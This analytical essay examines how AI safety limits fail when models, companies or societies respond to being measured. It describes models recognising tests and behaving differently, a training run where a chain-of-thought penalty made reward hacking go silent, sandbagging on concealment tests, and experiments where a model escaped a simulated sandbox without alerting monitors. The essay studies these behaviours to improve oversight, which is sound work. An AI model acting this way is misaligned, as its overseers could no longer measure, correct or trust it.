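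Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are hostages of one another. If one releases a dangerous model, the others may feel they have to follow, and a serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring legal consequences. The nuclear industry had the same problem and, in Bhardwaj's view, managed to regulate itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. Bad grades can raise a plant's insurance costs, which gives operators a financial reason to improve.

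This is a stronger argument for nuclear-style safety practices than for any particular margin. Companies can report incidents, inspect one another and require independent safeguards without agreeing on where an unrecoverable threshold lies. The record of criticality accidents also supports putting practices first, because people breaking or misunderstanding rules caused far more harm than errors in k did.

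Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a strong interest in what the rules say. The nuclear example does not fully answer this objection. American operators inspected one another under a government regulator that could close plants, and an AI version without such a regulator would be weaker.

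Safety margins have drawbacks even when everyone obeys them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. According to Constantin, the company said another pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, some people would die because of a long delay, though nobody can say in advance who they are.

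If there is no unrecoverable threshold, keeping a margin against it gives up these benefits for nothing. Nuclear engineers can sometimes rule out such a threshold. For example, natural uranium in ordinary water can never reach k = 1, so they don't need to keep a margin below that value. AI researchers have no theory that would let them rule out a loss of control, so they have to weigh the probability that such a threshold exists.

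Let q be the probability that an unrecoverable threshold exists, and h the chance that going ahead without the margin would cross it if it does. If the margin would prevent the crossing, it is worth having when

q · h · D > C

where D is the harm from a permanent loss of control and C is the cost of the margin. With q at one half and h at 2%, D has to be more than 100 times C. With q at one tenth, it has to be more than 500 times C. Doubt about the threshold therefore weakens the case for a margin in proportion, but does not remove it. Someone who regards the loss as the end of human influence over the future would accept either ratio, while someone who expects large benefits from AI soon and thinks people could always regain control would accept neither.

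Some safeguards are worthwhile even if q is zero. Astra can break into well-protected computers, so tighter security, monitoring and limits on access also protect people from ordinary crime. The case for holding back a model that already has adequate safeguards against known harms depends instead on q and h, which nobody has measured.

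## What changes when the system can respond to being measured?

The illustrative limit of 72 included an allowance for abilities that tests miss, on the assumption that this allowance would stay large enough as models improved. Such an assumption is reasonable for ice or uranium. Physical systems respond to what happens inside them, as the Chernobyl reactor did when its cooling water boiled, but they respond the same way whether or not anyone reads the detector. AI models, the companies that build them and the societies that use them can all change because of a measurement, or because of what people do with the result.

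### A gauge that reads low

Suppose a gauge measures how dangerous an AI system is, and it reads correctly up to 50. Above 50, the system's response to being measured makes the gauge show only half of the excess, so a reading of 60 means a true level of 70. The system need not intend this.

If hiding begins at level c, and the system hides a share h of everything above it, then above c

reading = c + (1 − h) · (true level − c)

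| True level | Reading if nothing is hidden | Reading if half is hidden | Reading if everything is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 65 | 50 |

The three systems give identical readings up to 50, so no analysis of those readings can tell them apart. Extrapolating from them means assuming that the same law holds beyond the last measurement, but here the law changes at 50.

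Suppose the true level rises by 10 points a year and researchers want to know when it will reach 100. At 50, they correctly expect to wait five more years. The system then starts hiding half of any rise above 50. Two years later, the gauge reads 60 and has been rising by 5 points a year, so they expect to wait eight more years instead of three. If the system hides the whole rise, the gauge stays at 50 for those two years, and they may conclude that the danger has stopped growing. On the scale used for the limit of 72, a model that scored 72 while hiding half of its ability above 50 would really be at 94, so hiding alone would use up 22 of the 28 points of margin.

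At Sandia, later neutron counts improved the projections. With the gauge, later readings make the forecast worse.

Hiding movement would distort some early-warning signals more than others. If the system hides half of every movement above 50, the variance of the readings falls to a quarter of its true value, so a real doubling of the variance would look like a halving. Autocorrelation would not change, because shrinking all the measurements by the same factor does not affect how strongly they are correlated. If the system hides all the movement, there are no fluctuations left to analyse.

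If a system distorts a measurement so that the readings rise more slowly, a careful observer would notice the change, but a real slowdown would look the same. To tell the two apart, researchers need a second measurement that the system does not distort in the same way.

### Models that recognise a test

A model shows "evaluation awareness" when it recognises that it may be being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, looks for this when testing leading models before release. In one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend. Anthropic found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models. The company said this made the model's behaviour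 in real use harder to predict, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can also often recognise tests, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

The 96% figure measures suspicion, not deception. A model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway. It may also be just as suspicious in real use, in which case the test would still be representative. Suspicion matters if it changes behaviour, and there is some evidence that it can. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

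A passing result is much less reassuring if even some dangerous models behave differently when tested. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a model that passes has a 12% chance of being dangerous.

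Repeating the test would fix this if the misses were independent. After a model passed ten tests, the chance that it was dangerous would be below 0.1%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, and if the same half of dangerous models recognise all ten, the chance stays at 11%. Nuclear engineers face the same problem when a single mistake can defeat two safeguards.

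One remedy is to make tests more realistic, for example by giving the model believable data and tools. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work doesn't require a convincing test, but it may reveal a dangerous tendency only when the model acts on it, which would be too late if the act can't be undone.

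### A penalty that taught silence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of "reward hacking", in which a model earns a good score through an unintended shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

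Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126, so silent shortcuts became roughly four times as common. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have reported a large improvement. That makes vocabulary a worse measure than the gauge in the example, whose reading never fell as the danger rose. Google could detect the problem because it also measured the solutions themselves.

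The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run without it, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The affected run was small and not part of any product, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this result to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

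Such accidents have happened elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind. The figure measures how often the pressure was present, but not how much it changed the model.

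A model does not have to plan any of this, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward. If a shortcut earns less when the model discusses it openly than when it stays silent, silent shortcuts become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers find the cause of such a problem.

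Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way, without intending to. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria and one in ten million happens to resist a drug. The drug kills all but 100, which can restore the infection in about 23 doublings. A doctor who expected the same dose to work again would be wrong, because the first treatment changed the population.

Giving a patient a drug breeds resistance, but taking a blood sample does not. Similarly, reading a model's reasoning creates no selection pressure until someone uses what they read to train the model. But developers who see a bad result and keep adjusting the training until the result improves are indirectly selecting for models that pass, even without an automatic penalty.

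Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If one bacterium in ten million resists each of two drugs, and the resistances are independent, only one in 100 trillion resists both. Doctors also hold some antibiotics in reserve. AI developers can likewise combine different kinds of measurement and keep some tests entirely out of training. How much this helps depends on whether the measurements fail independently.

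### Developers who have to meet a limit

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss would turn a research measurement into a target. Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. One is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as his comparison of OpenAI's models showed. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan explaining that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not the upper bound that a safety limit needs.

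The other two drawbacks come from how companies would react. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's concern that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

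An invented example shows how the second reaction would distort the measure. Suppose a company's models improve by 12 points a year, half from pretraining and half from reinforcement learning. A limit then stops progress in pretraining. The company moves those researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, where they are half as productive as they were in pretraining, and its models still improve by 9 points a year. Progress has slowed by a quarter, but it would seem to have stopped to someone who tracked only the pretraining loss.

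Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but independent researchers have similar concerns. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately crude example in which a company makes a very capable model's perplexity infinite. They say auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Even then, some cases would remain unclear, because a company may have good reasons to make changes that affect the measurement, such as dividing text into tokens differently or training a model on something other than predicting the next token.

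A limit also does not stop research. Lorica notes that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an "overhang". Other developers could steal it, and if the limit ended, its effects could arrive all at once. If a limit held back methods worth 6 points a year for two years, the first model trained afterwards could be 12 points better, but the calculation behind the limit of 72 allowed for a jump of at most 10.

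Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that people could lift the limit gradually or amend it as they discover tricks. They would also prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods. They think an imperfect limit can still slow AI down, which is compatible with Kaplan's point that the limit would be a poor measure of AI progress.

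A measure can also become unreliable when nobody is trying to get around it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when AI improved mainly through larger training runs, regulators could track chips and electricity and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. But according to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. Better methods had outpaced the growth in computing power. Anyone who judged those models by the size of their training runs would have misjudged them, although Anthropic had not set out to mislead anyone.

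Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They try to define this use so that companies can't escape the restriction by relabeling their work. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research go uncounted. As with nuclear margins, this makes the rule more reliable but forbids some things that are safe. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would also restrict safety research.

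### The same problem in economics

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version,

unemployment = 5% − ½ · (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation and the government lets it reach 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. But people soon learn to expect 4% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 4%. Past data would wrongly suggest that a country can keep unemployment at 4% by accepting 4% inflation. The government could hold unemployment down only by keeping inflation above what people expect, so inflation would have to rise indefinitely. In the 1970s, several countries had high inflation and high unemployment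 together.

The past relationship between loss and ability has the same weakness, because it comes from years when nobody had a reason to distort the loss. Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and available technology, and work out from that how people would behave under the new rules. Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues reason this way when they ask what a company that wants to stay ahead would do under a limit. This can reveal how a rule is likely to fail, but it does not guarantee good forecasts. Most models that economists built on Lucas's advice did not predict the 2008 financial crisis.

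### Thresholds that move

Climate forecasts can change how much carbon dioxide people emit, but they don't change the temperature at which Greenland's ice would tip. With AI, society's response can move the threshold. A society with weak computer security and no plans for shutting systems down may be unable to recover from a level of AI ability that a better prepared society might recover from.

Suppose the threshold is 40 points above today's best model, and ability grows by 12 points a year. If the threshold stays where it is, AI reaches it in just over three years. If better defences raise the threshold by 8 points a year, the gap closes by only 4 points a year, and AI takes ten years to reach it. If the threshold falls by 8 points a year, AI reaches it in two years. Even a perfect measurement of the model would be the same in all three cases, so researchers would also have to measure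 the defences.

Some defences are improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold improvement. Yet the testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tried. The result also concerns people who misuse a model, so it is weaker evidence about a model that acts against people's wishes.

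Other changes could lower the threshold. Competition leaves less time to test each model and prepare for it. Wider access lets more people run a capable model without safeguards and makes it impossible to recall every copy. If people lose skills by delegating their work, as in the model by Park and colleagues, a less capable AI might leave them unable to take back control. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured how far any of them would lower the threshold on a scale of AI ability.

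Warnings can move the threshold in either direction. If researchers report that a model is close to dangerous, governments may strengthen their defences, while rival companies may decide that a large reward is within reach and speed up. These reactions also make warnings hard to evaluate afterwards, because if people respond and no disaster follows, the record looks the same whether the warning was false or the response worked. Climate scientists can at least estimate how often their methods raise false alarms by running them on simulated systems that cannot tip. There is no comparable simulation of how companies and governments would react.

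### Reasons to keep measuring

Today's models may be too weak to hide much. In the gauge example, they would be below 50, where every reading is correct. AISI has relevant evidence from its work on "monitorability", which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Some of the results are reassuring, as 凤凰网科技 describes them. When researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, the models struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In another experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, and monitoring programs caught nearly all the breakouts that needed the most complex actions.

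The trend is less reassuring. In the simulation with the weakest protection, and with its own safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Written reasoning also reveals less as models become able to do more without it. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

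In May, AISI published a report warning that oversight could degrade. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says the report drew on 25 interviews with experts. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful.

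So current models' weakness at hiding things offers some protection, but we can't assume that stronger models will be as weak. It also protects only against concealment that takes skill. In Google's small training run, the penalty produced the silence without any strategy from the model. Researchers who want to measure how well a model can hide things also usually have to ask it to try, so a model that held back would seem less able to hide things than it was.

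A model may be less able to influence measurements of its internal activity than tests of its behaviour. For example, activation of the "toxic persona" feature identified by OpenAI had risen while behavioural tests still found no misalignment. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, though it comes from one model and four teams.

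An internal measurement is most useful if it fails in different cases from the behavioural tests. If developers add an internal check that independently catches 70% of dangerous models to the earlier test that catches only 45%, a model that passes both has a 4% chance of being dangerous, compared with 12% after the first test alone. But developers once thought of written reasoning as a view into the model too, and it became less reliable when training put pressure on it. The same could happen to an internal signal if developers trained models to keep it low. To keep the signal reliable, they would have to use it only to decide whether to stop or investigate.

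People could also set limits below the level at which a model can strategically conceal things. Concealment would then not distort any reading up to the limit, and extrapolation would work again. This is the most complete solution, but it depends on a second unknown threshold. If researchers think strategic concealment could begin anywhere between 40 and 80, a cautious limit would be 40, even if the lowest estimate of the unrecoverable threshold is 100.

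Developers may already be past that point. To conceal something strategically, a model has to recognise the test, have a reason to mislead the testers, and do so without leaving evidence. The results for Mythos 5.2 and Astra suggest that models are getting better at recognising tests and at working without written evidence. They do not establish that either model has a lasting reason to mislead anyone. If concealment began several models ago, keeping to such a limit would mean giving up models that many people already use.

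This second threshold is easier to look for, because people can cross it and recover. Researchers can build models that hide a known ability and see which tests find it, much as nuclear engineers check their codes against experiments in which they know the true k. Ryan Greenblatt and others did this in 2024 and found that further training on a few good examples of the hidden skill was often enough to bring it back. Tracking how well models can evade monitoring, as Kaplan proposes, would provide another estimate. Both methods are limited because a model trained or told to hide an ability may be easier to catch than one that hides it for its own reasons.

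An uncertain limit can still be useful. Suppose a company stops when its model reads 50, and there is a 5% chance that the unrecoverable threshold lies below 50 and a 20% chance that it lies below 80. If the reading is accurate, the company has accepted a 5% risk. If the model began concealing its true level before the reading reached 50, and that level is now 80, the risk is 20%. With a one in five chance of such concealment, the total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%. Half of that comes from the possibility that the reading is wrong, and the company could not find out whether it is wrong just by estimating the unrecoverable threshold better.
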